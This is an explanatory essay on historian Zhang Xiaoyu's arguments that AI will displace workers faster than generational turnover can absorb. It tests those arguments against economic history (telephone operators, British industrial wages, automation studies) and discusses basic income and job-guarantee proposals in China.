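# Zhang Xiaoyu on how societies absorb new technology, and what this means for AI

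## Who is Zhang Xiaoyu, and how does he reason from history?

Zhang Xiaoyu (张笑宇) is a Chinese independent scholar who writes about the history of technology and its effects on societies. He trained in the history of political thought, went to Germany for doctoral study, and later turned to technology. His books include 《技术与文明》 ("Technology and Civilization") and 《AI文明史·前史》 ("The Pre-history of AI Civilization", 2025). Much of what he has said about AI reaches English readers in translations published by 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site.

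His main claim about AI is that it is spreading too fast for the workforce to adjust over a generation. Earlier technologies, he argues, spread slowly enough for one generation of workers, such as coachmen, to retire while the next chose other occupations. He also proposes a "civilization contract" under which a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, would spare humanity.

The "pre-history" in the 2025 title seems to mean human history. A summary in the blog post *What are the main points of AI 文明史 前史 (張笑宇,2025)?* (kellychang2713, 2026) says that Zhang treats AI as the start of a new civilization and compares humans, relative to AI, to "prehistoric animals". ChatGPT wrote that summary from reviews and interviews, so it is a rough guide at best.

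### Arithmetic beneath history

Zhang holds that simple arithmetic underlies history. For example, he attributes the fall of dynasties to populations outgrowing their food. This is the reasoning of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population multiplies while the food supply grows only by fixed additions. A quantity that keeps multiplying eventually overtakes one that grows by fixed additions, whatever their starting sizes.

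The outcome depends little on the details, as an invented example shows. Suppose an empire has 50 million people and land that can feed 100 million. The population grows by 1% a year, while new fields and better methods let the land feed another 300,000 people each year. The empire looks comfortable for decades, but in year 95 the population passes the food supply. If better ministers doubled that yearly gain in food, they would only delay the shortage until year 127.

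Good government made the dynasty last 32 years longer, but it still ended the same way. This is roughly how someone who reasons like Zhang can conclude that rulers and policies matter less than the arithmetic. In a January 2026 interview, he called non-mathematical factors "less important variables".

The calculation is reliable only if the growth rates stay constant. In the industrial countries, they changed after Malthus wrote. Farm output grew faster than population and birth rates later fell, so the shortage he expected never became the norm. Hunger also does not bring down a government by itself, since grain stores, tax relief and the army's loyalty all affect whether a bad harvest leads to a revolt. The calculation can show that pressure is building on a dynasty, but it cannot by itself predict whether or when the dynasty will fall.

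### Emergence

Zhang uses population and food to explain how an old order breaks down, and emergence to explain how a new one appears. Emergence is his term for complex order that arises when many simple parts follow simple rules at large scale.

One of his cases is the ant colony. In many species, an ant that finds food lays a scent trail on its way home, and other ants tend to follow the stronger scent. Ants on a short route complete more trips in the same time, so the short route collects more scent and draws more ants. The colony settles on a good path even though no ant has compared it with the alternatives.

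His other case is China's market reforms. From the late 1970s, the government let farming households keep or sell what they grew beyond a quota. Millions of household decisions under this simple rule led to prices, traders and new rural businesses, many of which nobody had planned.

Zhang applies the same idea to AI. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns by repeatedly predicting the next token in a text, a small unit that is often part of a word. After training with this simple rule at enormous scale, the model can translate or write software, although nobody programmed those skills into it. But Zhang calls the emergence of AI's intelligence a belief, and does not present it as proven science.

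That label seems right. Ant colonies and market reforms show that order can arise in this way, but they don't let us predict what a particular system will do as it grows. Many things, such as heaps of sand, grow without becoming more intelligent. So a reader could accept everything Zhang says about ants and still doubt that larger models lead to superintelligence.

This doubt affects his worry about jobs less, because that worry depends only on models doing useful work cheaply, whatever the reason they can.

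### Human equivalence

Zhang gives figures for how cheaply AI works, using a measure he calls "human equivalence", the number of humans an AI equals in the speed and cost of producing intelligent output. He counts that output in tokens, the unit in which AI companies price the use of their models. The token has some official standing in China. Fortune (2026) reported that Liu Liehong, the head of the country's main data regulator, introduced a Chinese word for it, *ciyuan*, in March 2026, and described tokens as a "settlement unit" between the supply of technology and commercial demand.

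A person, by Zhang's figures, produces about 200 tokens a minute and at most 200,000 a day. To get from the first number to the second takes 1,000 minutes, or 16 hours and 40 minutes, so the daily figure describes somebody who talks through every waking hour. A model produces a million tokens for about one yuan. The sum is then short:

- The person's daily maximum, bought from a model, costs 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × 1 yuan = 0.2 yuan.
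- Zhang says he could hardly live in Beijing on 100 yuan a day.
- 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500, so the person costs 500 times as much as the model for the same quantity of text.

The 100 yuan is the cost of survival, not a wage. A real salary would widen the gap, but the lower figure has a harsher implication. Workers who compete with a machine can accept lower pay, but they cannot keep accepting less than they need to live. Assuming that the person talks nonstop also makes the gap smaller. By the same method, someone who finishes 5,000 tokens of text in a day, a productive day for most writers, costs 20,000 times as much as the model.

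Zhang adds a caveat: meaningful output costs more than raw output. How much more matters a great deal, because models now do much of their work as agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps and use tokens at every step. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) carried an estimate that such work could take 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as many tokens as a simple question and answer. Suppose those multiples applied to every token of finished text. Zhang's ratio would then change like this:

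| Tokens used per token of finished text | Model's cost for 200,000 finished tokens | Person's cost (100 yuan) compared with the model's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 yuan | 500 times as much |
| 10 | 2 yuan | 50 times as much |
| 100 | 20 yuan | 5 times as much |
| 500 | 100 yuan | the same |
| 1,000 | 200 yuan | half as much |

The bottom rows overstate human output, since nobody produces 200,000 tokens of finished work in a day. However, the 500 to 1 ratio is for plain text generation, and the advantage can shrink a lot on tasks that need many steps.

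Prices also matter, and they did not all move in one direction in 2026. A post on the investor feed of Futu, a brokerage, circulating by June 2026, said the price of a single token was falling while the total cost of using AI was rising. It listed Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba Cloud as having raised fees for some AI services over the previous quarter, and cited shortages of chips, electricity and data centers. Tencent and Alibaba had also ended free trials and were charging more for their models. An investor feed is weak evidence, and fee increases on some services do not give a new price per million tokens. It is safer to treat Zhang's one yuan as a variable. If the price rose tenfold and nothing else changed, the person would still cost 50 times as much as the model. The costs would be equal if, for example, the price rose tenfold and the work also took 50 times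 as many tokens.

A bigger difficulty is that tokens may be the wrong thing to count. Fortune reported that China was processing 140 trillion tokens a day by the spring of 2026. At a daily maximum of 200,000 tokens per person, that is equivalent to 700 million people, or about half the country's population. This figure overstates how much labor China gained, partly because tokens processed usually include the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. Much of the output also replaces no one's work, or is a draft that somebody throws away.

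The industry has its own version of this argument. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, Robin Li, the founder of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has proposed counting "daily active agents" instead, meaning the agents that help people complete tasks and deliver results on a given day. The research firm International Data Corporation put the number of active agents worldwide at 28.6 million in 2025 and expected 79.4 million in 2026. This is closer to a count of work done, though an agent that books a table and one that rewrites a company's accounting software each add one to the total. (Baidu also has an interest in the answer, since it sells AI services.)

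A token count leaves out quality, most obviously. A contract with one wrong figure has the same number of tokens as a correct one. The count also leaves out responsibility, which can cost more than the tokens. In an invented example, an agent spends 2 million tokens on each attempt at a task, which is 2 yuan at Zhang's price, and succeeds half the time, so each success costs 4 yuan in tokens. If a person who earns 1 yuan a minute must spend ten minutes checking every attempt, each success also costs 20 yuan in checking. Even free tokens would cut the 24-yuan total by only a sixth.

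The measure leaves out physical work. A nurse lifting a patient or an electrician rewiring a kitchen produces hardly any tokens. Human equivalence therefore applies only to jobs whose product is text or something close to it, such as translation, programming and much office work. Many people do these jobs, particularly in cities like Beijing, but they are a narrower group than the word "human" implies.

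### Arithmetic or institutions?

Zhang's views on how much weight to give calculations like this one are in tension. In the January 2026 interview, he treats everything non-mathematical as a less important variable, but in a June 2026 article he holds that institutions, economic structure and demand help determine what effects a technology has.

The two statements are partly compatible if arithmetic determines where a society ends up, while institutions determine how quickly it gets there and who bears the losses. In the example of the empire, the better ministers delayed the shortage by 32 years. But this reading is awkward for Zhang, because his claim about AI is about speed. If the problem is that AI arrives before a generation can retire, then anything that slows its adoption by twenty years directly affects that problem. With the ratio still at 500 to 1, a hospital might keep its clerks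 long after software could do their work for less, because the law requires a human signature or because nobody has found the time to reorganize the office.

The market reforms also fit the June position better than the January one. Chinese farmers could make the same calculations before the reforms as after them, but a political decision changed the rule about who kept the surplus. Emergence requires simple rules to start from, and in an economy many of those rules are institutions.

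The June version therefore seems stronger, and it changes how to read his numbers. Human equivalence roughly indicates how strong an employer's incentive to replace people might be. How many people employers replace, and how fast, also depends on the factors Zhang considered less important in January.

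## How did societies absorb earlier technologies, and why does he think AI is different?

Zhang thinks societies absorbed earlier technologies largely through generational turnover, as older workers retired and young people could choose other occupations. Workers don't have to learn a new trade at fifty, and an occupation can shrink without most of its members losing their jobs.

### The coachman and his children

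His example is the horse-drawn carriage. A prototype of the car exists around 1880, but carriage passengers still need coachmen. Cars are not mass-produced until around 1910. By then, a man who drove a carriage in 1880 has retired, and his children have never entered the trade. Zhang has told this story in two versions that differ in their details, so the dates are best treated as approximate.

These figures are roughly right. Karl Benz applied for a patent on his three-wheeled car in 1886. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908 and introduced the moving assembly line in 1913. The interval was therefore 22 to 27 years rather than 30.

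Whether this is long enough depends on the length of a career. Suppose, as an invented example, that a trade has equal numbers of workers at every age from 20 to 60, that everyone retires at 60, and that nobody new joins. Each year, 2.5% of the original workers retire. If all the jobs disappear at a steady rate, the outcome is:

| Years until the last job disappears | Workers who reach retirement first | Workers who lose their jobs |
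|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 75% | 25% |
| 40 | 100% | none |

Thirty years would therefore spare most coachmen, but not the youngest quarter.

However, Zhang probably starts the clock too early. Turnover works only if young people stop entering the trade, and in 1890 they had little reason to avoid it, since cars were rare and cities were full of horses. Someone who became a coachman at 20 in 1900 was only 30 when mass production began. The interval that matters runs from the time when newcomers can see the decline coming to the time when the jobs are gone, and it can be short. The London General Omnibus Company began using motor buses in 1902 and ran its last horse bus in 1911. A driver who was 30 at the start of that change was 39 at the end. (Some drivers could learn to drive the new buses, a way of adjusting that the coachman story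 leaves out.)

Zhang argues that there is no such interval with AI. He says AI reached doctoral level in less time than a person needs to complete a doctorate. This is plausible as a claim about test scores. When researchers released GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in November 2023, the best model they tested scored 39%, while people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the subject scored 65%. Less than a year later, OpenAI's o1 model outscored doctoral experts on the hardest part of the test.

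The comparison with a doctorate extends the problem to young people. The coachman's children could choose well because the work they trained for still existed when they finished. A student who starts a five-year course in a field that AI masters in three years has no such assurance, even if the choice looked sensible at the time.

### The telephone operators

Economists can test the idea of generational turnover against a well-documented case, the automation of telephone switching. In the early 20th century, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. This work grew faster than the number of customers, because each new subscriber could call all the existing ones. An exchange with 10,000 subscribers had almost 50 million possible pairs. Mechanical switching let callers connect their own calls with a rotary dial, which replaced most local operators.

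Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what this did to the women involved. In 1920, AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, was the country's largest employer, and telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for women. Over the next twenty years, telephone companies mechanized exchanges serving more than half of the national network. Because they did this one city at a time, the two economists could compare cities that had changed over with similar cities that had not. They dated the changeovers from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles, and focused on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people. Of these, 261 had changed over by 1940, and each city usually did so all at once.

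To see what happened to existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual women from one census to the next, ten years later. They used family trees to trace women who changed their names when they married. They compared operators in the mechanized cities with operators elsewhere, and with women in other jobs who closely matched them in age, race, marital status and neighborhood. To study later entrants, they compared successive groups of young women before and after each city's changeover.

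The existing operators did badly. Ten years later, they were less likely than the comparison groups to be operators or to be working at all. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, while others, especially the older women, left the workforce.

An entry-level job largely disappeared for younger women. The number of 16- to 25-year-olds working as operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a changeover. Only about 2% of working women in this age group were operators at any one time, but turnover was high, so many more would have held the job at some point. If each stayed for two of the ten years, for instance, about 10% of the group would have been operators. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the changeover may have closed off entry-level jobs for as many as 10% to 15% of the most affected cohorts.

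Yet the employment rate of these later cohorts did not fall. Young women became typists and secretaries instead, or took lower-paid work such as food service. The wage data are limited, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that local wages settled at a significantly lower level.

This is good evidence for Zhang's mechanism. Women who had not yet chosen an occupation adapted, while those with the least time to adjust and the most invested in the job suffered the most. It is also evidence of a harm missing from the coachman story, in which the coachman retires on schedule. In any real occupation, some people are mid-career when the machine arrives.

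How far this case applies to AI is harder to judge. Many operators would have left the workforce within a decade anyway, so turnover was much faster than it would be among coachmen. They were also a much smaller share of the workforce than the people whose jobs AI might affect. On the other hand, Feigenbaum and Gross think that operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers at risk today will, and most local economies still adjusted. The exceptions seem to have been cities that depended on manufacturing and cities where the Great Depression had weakened demand. In those cities, more jobs appear to have been lost than created.

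### British wages during industrialization

In Britain's industrial revolution, the next generation did not do so well. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage, or what wages could buy, rose by only 12%. If wages had kept pace, workers in 1840 would have earned about 30% more than they did. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in an 1845 book.

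This change was slow, at least on average. In the worst stretch, from 1800 to 1830, output per worker grew by 0.63% a year while real wages did not grow at all. There was also enough time for generational turnover, since someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 in 1840. That generation's children and grandchildren entered an economy that produced far more per worker, but they were paid little better. So even the young may not gain from a slow transition.

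Allen attributes the end of the wage stagnation to investment, with little role for retirement. New technology increased the demand for capital, such as machines and factories, faster than savers could supply it. The rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to more than 20% by the middle of the 19th. Profits grew from 20% of national income to over 40%, while labor's share fell from about 60% to around half. But the owners invested part of their profits, and by mid-century, after about two generations, the stock of capital had caught up with what the technology required. Wages then rose along with productivity.

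Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in several English counties, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Britain, the first industrial society, is therefore a problem for any claim that generational turnover spared earlier societies severe upheaval.

Historians still dispute how much of this to blame on technology. Some point to bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars, and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, goes further and argues that workers' incomes grew faster than output per person, which would mean workers gained more than other groups. Allen finds Clark's wage and output figures unconvincing.

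Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, takes a position between them. He agrees that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of wages, but he finds that labor's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because workers do not mainly buy the goods they make. If a weaver's pay rises by 10% while cloth becomes 20% cheaper and bread 10% more expensive, the employer is paying 37.5% more measured in cloth, but the weaver can buy no more bread than before. If Crafts is right, it is much less clear that factory owners took the workers' share of the gains, though this makes little difference to what the workers could afford.

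Wages have also stagnated at other times while output grew. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, divides the last four centuries in Britain and the United States into four phases. Output per worker grew in all of them. Average real wages grew from 1620 to 1770 and from 1840 to the 1970s. Between 1770 and 1840 and after 1970, they were flat and wage inequality increased. This record includes long periods when workers shared in the gains from new technology, but Zhang can't treat them as the normal result of slow change.

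### Transmitting and producing intelligence

Zhang also thinks AI is a different kind of technology. He argues that printing, the internet and software package and transmit intelligence, while AI produces it. A printed medical textbook carries a doctor's knowledge to more places, but somebody in each place still has to read it, examine the patient and decide what to do. Cheaper books make that person more useful, whereas a model that works out the diagnosis does part of their job.

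The distinction is blurry, particularly for software. A payroll program calculates wages rather than just passing on a clerk's sums. A mechanical telephone exchange took over small decisions about where to route each call. Machines have long done some mental work, and the new thing about AI seems to be how many occupations it can enter at once.

This breadth is a problem for generational turnover, which depends on young people finding other kinds of work. Feigenbaum and Gross considered several reasons why young women's employment held up after their cities lost the telephone operator jobs. Dial telephones did little for productivity and directly supported jobs only in the telephone industry. The best explanation they found was that young women had become easier to hire, and employers found new uses for them. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs, for example, was in industries that had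 not employed such workers before.

But by Zhang's measure of human equivalence, typing and secretarial work are well within what AI can do cheaply. If an employer thinks of new office work today, a model may be able to do that too. People could still work in food service, but it paid less than operating a switchboard.

The two differences Zhang identifies therefore threaten different groups. AI's speed mainly threatens people in mid-career, as the mechanical exchange threatened existing operators. Its ability to produce intelligence threatens people who have not started work yet, and a slower transition would help them much less. The severity of that second threat depends on what new jobs appear and how many of them involve the physical work or responsibility that human equivalence leaves out.

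### How fast do organizations change?

Zhang's comparison with a doctorate concerns what AI can do, but workers lose their jobs only when employers use it to replace them, which can happen much later. Mechanical telephone switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began using it to automate operators' work only in the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, put the whole process at nearly a century, even though operators had once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce and automating their work could save the company a great deal.

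The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument about AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that human and organizational change, more than capability, will determine how fast its effects arrive. This challenges Zhang more seriously than doubts about the technology would, because they accept most of what he says about AI's abilities.

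Some evidence for it comes from software, where AI is already very capable. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

One possible reason is that writing code is only part of producing software, so a very large gain in coding can become a modest one for the whole organization. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 36 of them coding, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast. Coding now takes about 13 hours, but deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved still take 64. The total falls to 77 hours, so the team can release about 30% more. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 56% more. These hours are invented to fit the study's two figures, and more coding activity is not the same as faster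 coding. The 56% limit would also rise if AI took over the testing and approval.

Zhang could reasonably reply that adoption measured in years is still shorter than a working life. In the invented trade with forty-year careers, employers who took ten years to replace everyone would still put three-quarters of the original workers out of a job. If they took twenty years, it would be half. Generational turnover could absorb the complete loss of an occupation only if employers took about forty years. AT&T was that slow, but it would be risky to assume every employer will be. A slow national average can also hide sudden local changes, as it did for operators in small cities that switched to dial all at once.

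The reply is weaker if AI shrinks occupations without eliminating them. If 2.5% of workers retire each year, an occupation can lose 30% of its jobs over twelve years without layoffs. If the same loss took three years, retirement would cover only 7.5%, and the other 22.5% of workers would lose their jobs. So Zhang needs to show that AI will remove a large share of an occupation's jobs quickly, and he can't establish that from the speed at which models improve. Even over twelve years, employers who rely on retirement to cut jobs have to stop hiring, so the young people they would have hired have to find other work, as the would-be telephone operators did.

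## Who gains when a technology spreads, and what does he propose for people AI displaces?

Young people can avoid a shrinking trade only if there is other work to take up. For Zhang, that depends on how a technology changes industrial chains, meaning all the firms and workers needed to supply, make, sell and maintain a product. He argues that steam engines, cars and refrigerators lengthened these chains and created jobs, while automation since the 1970s has shortened them.

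### Longer and shorter chains

A carriage needs a builder, a driver and someone to look after the horse. A car needs steel, glass, rubber and thousands of parts, as well as dealers, mechanics, filling stations and paved roads. Most of the jobs this creates are outside the car factory, and many suit people who know nothing about engines.

Automation can work the other way. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people work in a car's industrial chain, ten of them welders. A factory replaces the welders with robots, which take three people to build and maintain. The chain now employs 93 people for the same number of cars. If the robots make cars cheaper, sales may grow, but they would have to grow by about 7.5% to restore the lost jobs.

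Zhang's example is Detroit's car workers. There is good evidence that robots hurt places like Detroit. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007 and found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. The car industry used more robots than any other.

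But Detroit's decline began too early to fit Zhang's dates. The historian Thomas Sugrue, in *The Origins of the Urban Crisis* (1996), found that the city lost 134,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1963, when Americans were buying more cars than ever. Automation was already one cause, and companies were also moving production to the suburbs and to other states. Japanese imports later added to the losses. When a plant moves, its jobs move with it, though the chain may be as long as before.

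Zhang also draws on a report from a US Senate committee chaired by Marco Rubio. If he means *Made in China 2025 and the Future of American Industry* (2019), that report is about Chinese competition in advanced manufacturing, so it is better evidence of jobs moving abroad than of machines eliminating them.

### What the productivity figures show

Zhang supports his division of history with figures for total factor productivity, the part of output growth that added capital or labor does not explain. Economists often use it to measure technical progress. In the United States, he says, it grew by 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970 but by only 1.03% between 1994 and 2004.

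The figures come from the American economist Robert Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). An article that the blog Daily Quiddity (2016) reposted also gives his figure for the years in between, which changes the picture:

| Period | Growth in US total factor productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% |

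Zhang's second figure therefore covers a recovery, in which productivity growth nearly doubled. American employers also added about 17 million jobs that decade.

The economist Robert Solow made his famous remark, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," during the earlier slump. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) dates it to 1987, seven years before the recovery began, so Solow can't have been commenting on the 1994–2004 figure.

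A bigger problem with using slow productivity growth as evidence of lost jobs is that mass replacement should normally speed up productivity growth. If machines replace workers and output stays the same, output per hour rises. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, found that output per hour grew by 2.82% a year in 1920–1970 and 1.75% in 1970–2006, while total hours of work grew by 0.89% and 1.42% a year. At that rate, Americans were working about two-thirds more hours in total in 2006 than in 1970, largely because the population had grown and more women had taken jobs.

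Gordon himself attributes the slowdown to inventions becoming narrower. In *Off Its Pinnacle*, Gordon (2016) summarizes the book as arguing that inventions such as electricity and the combustion engine changed nearly everything about daily life in the century before 1970, while later digital inventions mainly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information. He argues that offices had finished replacing paper with networked computers by about 2005, and that office work then changed little for a decade. His view that technology did too little after 1970 is almost the opposite of Zhang's complaint.

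Some workers did suffer in the way Zhang describes. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one fell from 98% in the 1950s to 88% by the time of Gordon's 2018 paper, and to 84% among those with no more than a high school education. Gordon links this to the loss of stable, middle-income jobs, which he blames on weaker unions and plant closings caused by globalization, as well as on machines.

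Acemoglu and Restrepo give Zhang better support than the productivity figures do. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they argue that automation reduces demand for labor by moving tasks from people to machines, while new tasks in which people have an advantage increase it. They estimate that from 1947 to 1987, automation reduced labor demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks increased it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks increased it by only 0.35%. That gap would reduce labor demand by about 10% over thirty years if nothing else changed.

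Acemoglu and Restrepo also explain how automation can eliminate jobs without raising productivity much. If a worker costs $20 an hour and a machine that does the same work costs $19, the employer buys the machine. The worker loses the job, and the economy saves only a dollar an hour. They call such machines "so-so technologies".

So Zhang seems to be right about the direction of change, though the turn came later than he says and a shortage of new tasks was only half of the problem. His figures for human equivalence also make this period a poor guide to AI. If a model could do a person's work for one five-hundredth of the cost, as those figures imply, it would not be a so-so technology, because it would save a great deal of money. The effect on workers would depend on who received the savings and what they spent them on.

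### The 1% and the 99%

Zhang expects the savings to go to very few people. He forecasts that AI will replace 99% of human jobs and split society into a 1% and a 99%.

The claim that 99% of people will lose their jobs is separate from the claim that they will become dependent on the other 1%. The first goes well beyond the text-based jobs that human equivalence covers. The second depends on who owns the AI companies. If a public fund owned them and paid out their profits, the 99% could lose their jobs without becoming dependent on the 1%.

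An editors' summary of his argument calls the outcome a "high-level Middle Ages", which may not be his own wording. The comparison is, if anything, too hopeful, because the owners in Zhang's forecast hardly need anyone. Medieval lords needed peasants to work the land, which gave the peasants some bargaining power, especially after the Black Death made labor scarce.

Some people in the AI industry have similar fears. Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers Silicon Valley, told 80,000 Hours that the AI community promotes the belief that people without a stake in frontier AI will lose their economic leverage. Her account shows that the idea is widespread among people who build AI, but they also have reasons to think their own shares will be valuable. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doubts that AI will create a permanently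 idle class, though she still wants the government to repair the safety net.

Zhang sees universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, as money elites give up to keep society stable. People whose work nobody needs can't strike for a larger share of output, as workers can, so their leverage is mostly the threat of disorder. The payment therefore has to be large enough to keep the peace, but it doesn't have to grow with the economy. If output per person rose from 100 to 300 while the payment stayed at 20, the recipients' share would fall from 20% to under 7%.

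One precedent is the social insurance that Otto von Bismarck introduced in Germany in the 1880s, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. The schemes outlived that purpose and became far more generous, so a benefit's origin doesn't determine what it becomes. Zhang could answer that German workers had unions, votes and jobs that somebody needed them to do, while workers displaced by AI might keep only their votes.

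### Two cash experiments

Zhang refers to a cash experiment in Kenya, which is the largest and longest test of the idea. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, reported its results after about two years. The experiment covers 295 poor rural villages in four groups:

| Villages | What each adult receives |
|---|---|
| 44 | About $0.75 a day for 12 years |
| 80 | About $0.75 a day for 2 years |
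| 71 | About $500 at once |
| 100 | Nothing (the comparison group) |

The recipients did not work less overall. Many moved from wage work to working for themselves, and people in the 12-year and lump-sum groups started more businesses than people in the two-year group.

The first two groups had received the same amount of money by then. The main difference was that one expected ten more years of payments. Some people in that group pooled their payments in savings clubs and took turns receiving a large sum, which they could invest. This matters for Zhang's reading of UBI, because recipients who believe that elites can withdraw the money whenever there is no unrest may use it much more cautiously than people with a long-term promise.

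The results from the United States are less encouraging. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed a trial in Texas and Illinois that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) found that the payments reduced the share of recipients in the labor market by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Not counting the payments, recipients earned about $1,500 a year less than the comparison group. But their payments were $11,400 a year higher, so they were still much better off.

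The difference is not very surprising. A Kenyan villager who can't get a loan may use cash to open a shop, while an American with a tiring job may use it to work a shorter week. Neither experiment tests the situation Zhang worries about, because the recipients lived in economies where work was available, and other people's earnings paid for the transfers.

### Universal basic jobs

Zhang therefore proposes universal basic jobs (UBJ), or deliberately created jobs, in addition to a basic income. The policy is meant to give society one or two generations to adjust, as slower technologies used to.

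This would be expensive but perhaps possible. Zhang's figure for survival in Beijing is 100 yuan a day, or 36,500 yuan a year. Paying that to 50 million people would cost about 1.8 trillion yuan a year, or 1.4% of China's output in 2024. If 99% of China's roughly 730 million workers needed it, the cost would be about 20% of output. These sums exclude the cost of supervisors, premises and tools, but also the value of whatever the jobs produce.

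China has paid for a smaller transition before. According to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*, the central government committed 100 billion yuan between 2016 and 2020 to support an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers. That is about 77,000 yuan each, or two years at Zhang's survival rate. In the mining city of Wuhai, the money paid for early retirement, severance and delayed wages, and local authorities attracted new employers. By 2020, the city's chemical industry employed more people than its coal mines.

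Wuhai's approach worked because there was another industry to attract. Ordinary job subsidies have a worse record. Stephen G. cites a 2023 study which found that employment was higher when firms received subsidies, but that the gains reversed a year later. A Chinese internet user described how this can happen, saying that their company has to hire hundreds of graduates it doesn't need each year, and that most of them leave or lose their jobs within a year.

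UBJ also has a problem that more money wouldn't solve. If the government keeps old occupations alive and lets everyone join, it pays the coachman's children to become coachmen, and the next generation will need the same help. Reserving the jobs for people in mid-career would avoid this, but the young would then need something else to do, and it is hard to see what that would be if AI really replaces 99% of jobs. UBJ makes more sense if AI replaces fewer jobs than Zhang forecasts.

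### Cai Fang's alternative

Cai Fang, a leading Chinese labor economist and former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, starts from much the same history. In his 2024 article *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he accepts that past technologies eventually created better jobs, but says the people who got them were usually not the people who had lost the old ones, and often not even of the same generation. He also agrees that AI is different, but he thinks there is still time, as long as AI has not completely replaced human labor.

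Cai (2026), in the introduction to his book *New Trends in China's Employment*, expects AI to affect jobs in two phases. In the first, AI destroys jobs that require less skill and creates jobs that require more, so people with more training replace people with less. In the second, AI matches or surpasses human intelligence and, with the help of robots, tends to replace all jobs, so differences in skill between people stop mattering.

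Training can therefore protect individual workers in the first phase, but it would do little in the second. Cai still wants to invest in people then, but he would rely mainly on social protection. He and Zhang disagree less about the eventual outcome than about how much can be done before it arrives.

Cai (2026), in *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, argues for public funding because a company profits at once when it replaces a worker, while the benefits of creating jobs come later and go largely to society. He wants the government to steer AI development toward helping workers do more and to pay for lifelong training. He also uses UBI as a reference point for improving China's existing programs, for example by raising the minimum living allowance and giving all older people an unconditional basic pension.

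That pension could partly substitute for UBJ. A displaced worker of 58 with a secure pension can retire, as Zhang's coachman did. China, however, is gradually raising its retirement age.

In the 2024 article, Cai suggests something close to UBJ. He imagines a self-described writer who has never published or earned anything. Official surveys do not count this person as employed, but a rich enough society could decide to recognize the writing as a job and pay for it. Zhang sees UBI as money paid to keep society stable, while Cai presents such payments as a way to share the gains from higher productivity.

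### Evidence from China in 2026

In July 2026, Peking University's National School of Development (2026) published talks by Cai and by Li Qiang, a vice president of the recruitment company Zhaopin. Cai expects AI to first hit young people with entry-level skills and workers over 50 with less schooling. He also points out that each new urban job in China once added almost one job to total employment, but this ratio fell sharply between 2000 and 2024 as more of the new jobs offset jobs lost elsewhere. Most of the decline happened before AI could have had much effect. Cai attributes it to structural change and earlier automation, though rising retirements could also lower the ratio.

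Li's figures are closer to Cai's first phase than to Zhang's forecast. In a 2026 survey, 47% of firms planned to keep their staffing stable while using AI, 18.3% were expanding and 14.7% planned cuts. These shares add up to only 80%. In a similar survey in 2024, firms leaned toward reducing staff. Most of the displaced workers Li's team interviewed had found work again by May 2026.

AI replaced up to 90% of translation jobs in 2024, by Li's account, but hiring recovered in early 2026. The new jobs combine translation with business negotiation and looking after clients, which a token count doesn't measure. It is unclear how many of the original translators got these jobs. Displaced workers may not qualify for the new work. Data labeling, for example, used to be open to people with a junior college education or less, but employers hiring AI trainers now generally ask for a master's degree.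 This is what Cai means when he says that different people get the new jobs.

The evidence has serious limits. Li warns that the findings apply only to Zhaopin's sample, and plans can change quickly. Re-employment is also weak evidence of job quality. Some of the people his team interviewed had kept their jobs but worked longer hours for less pay.

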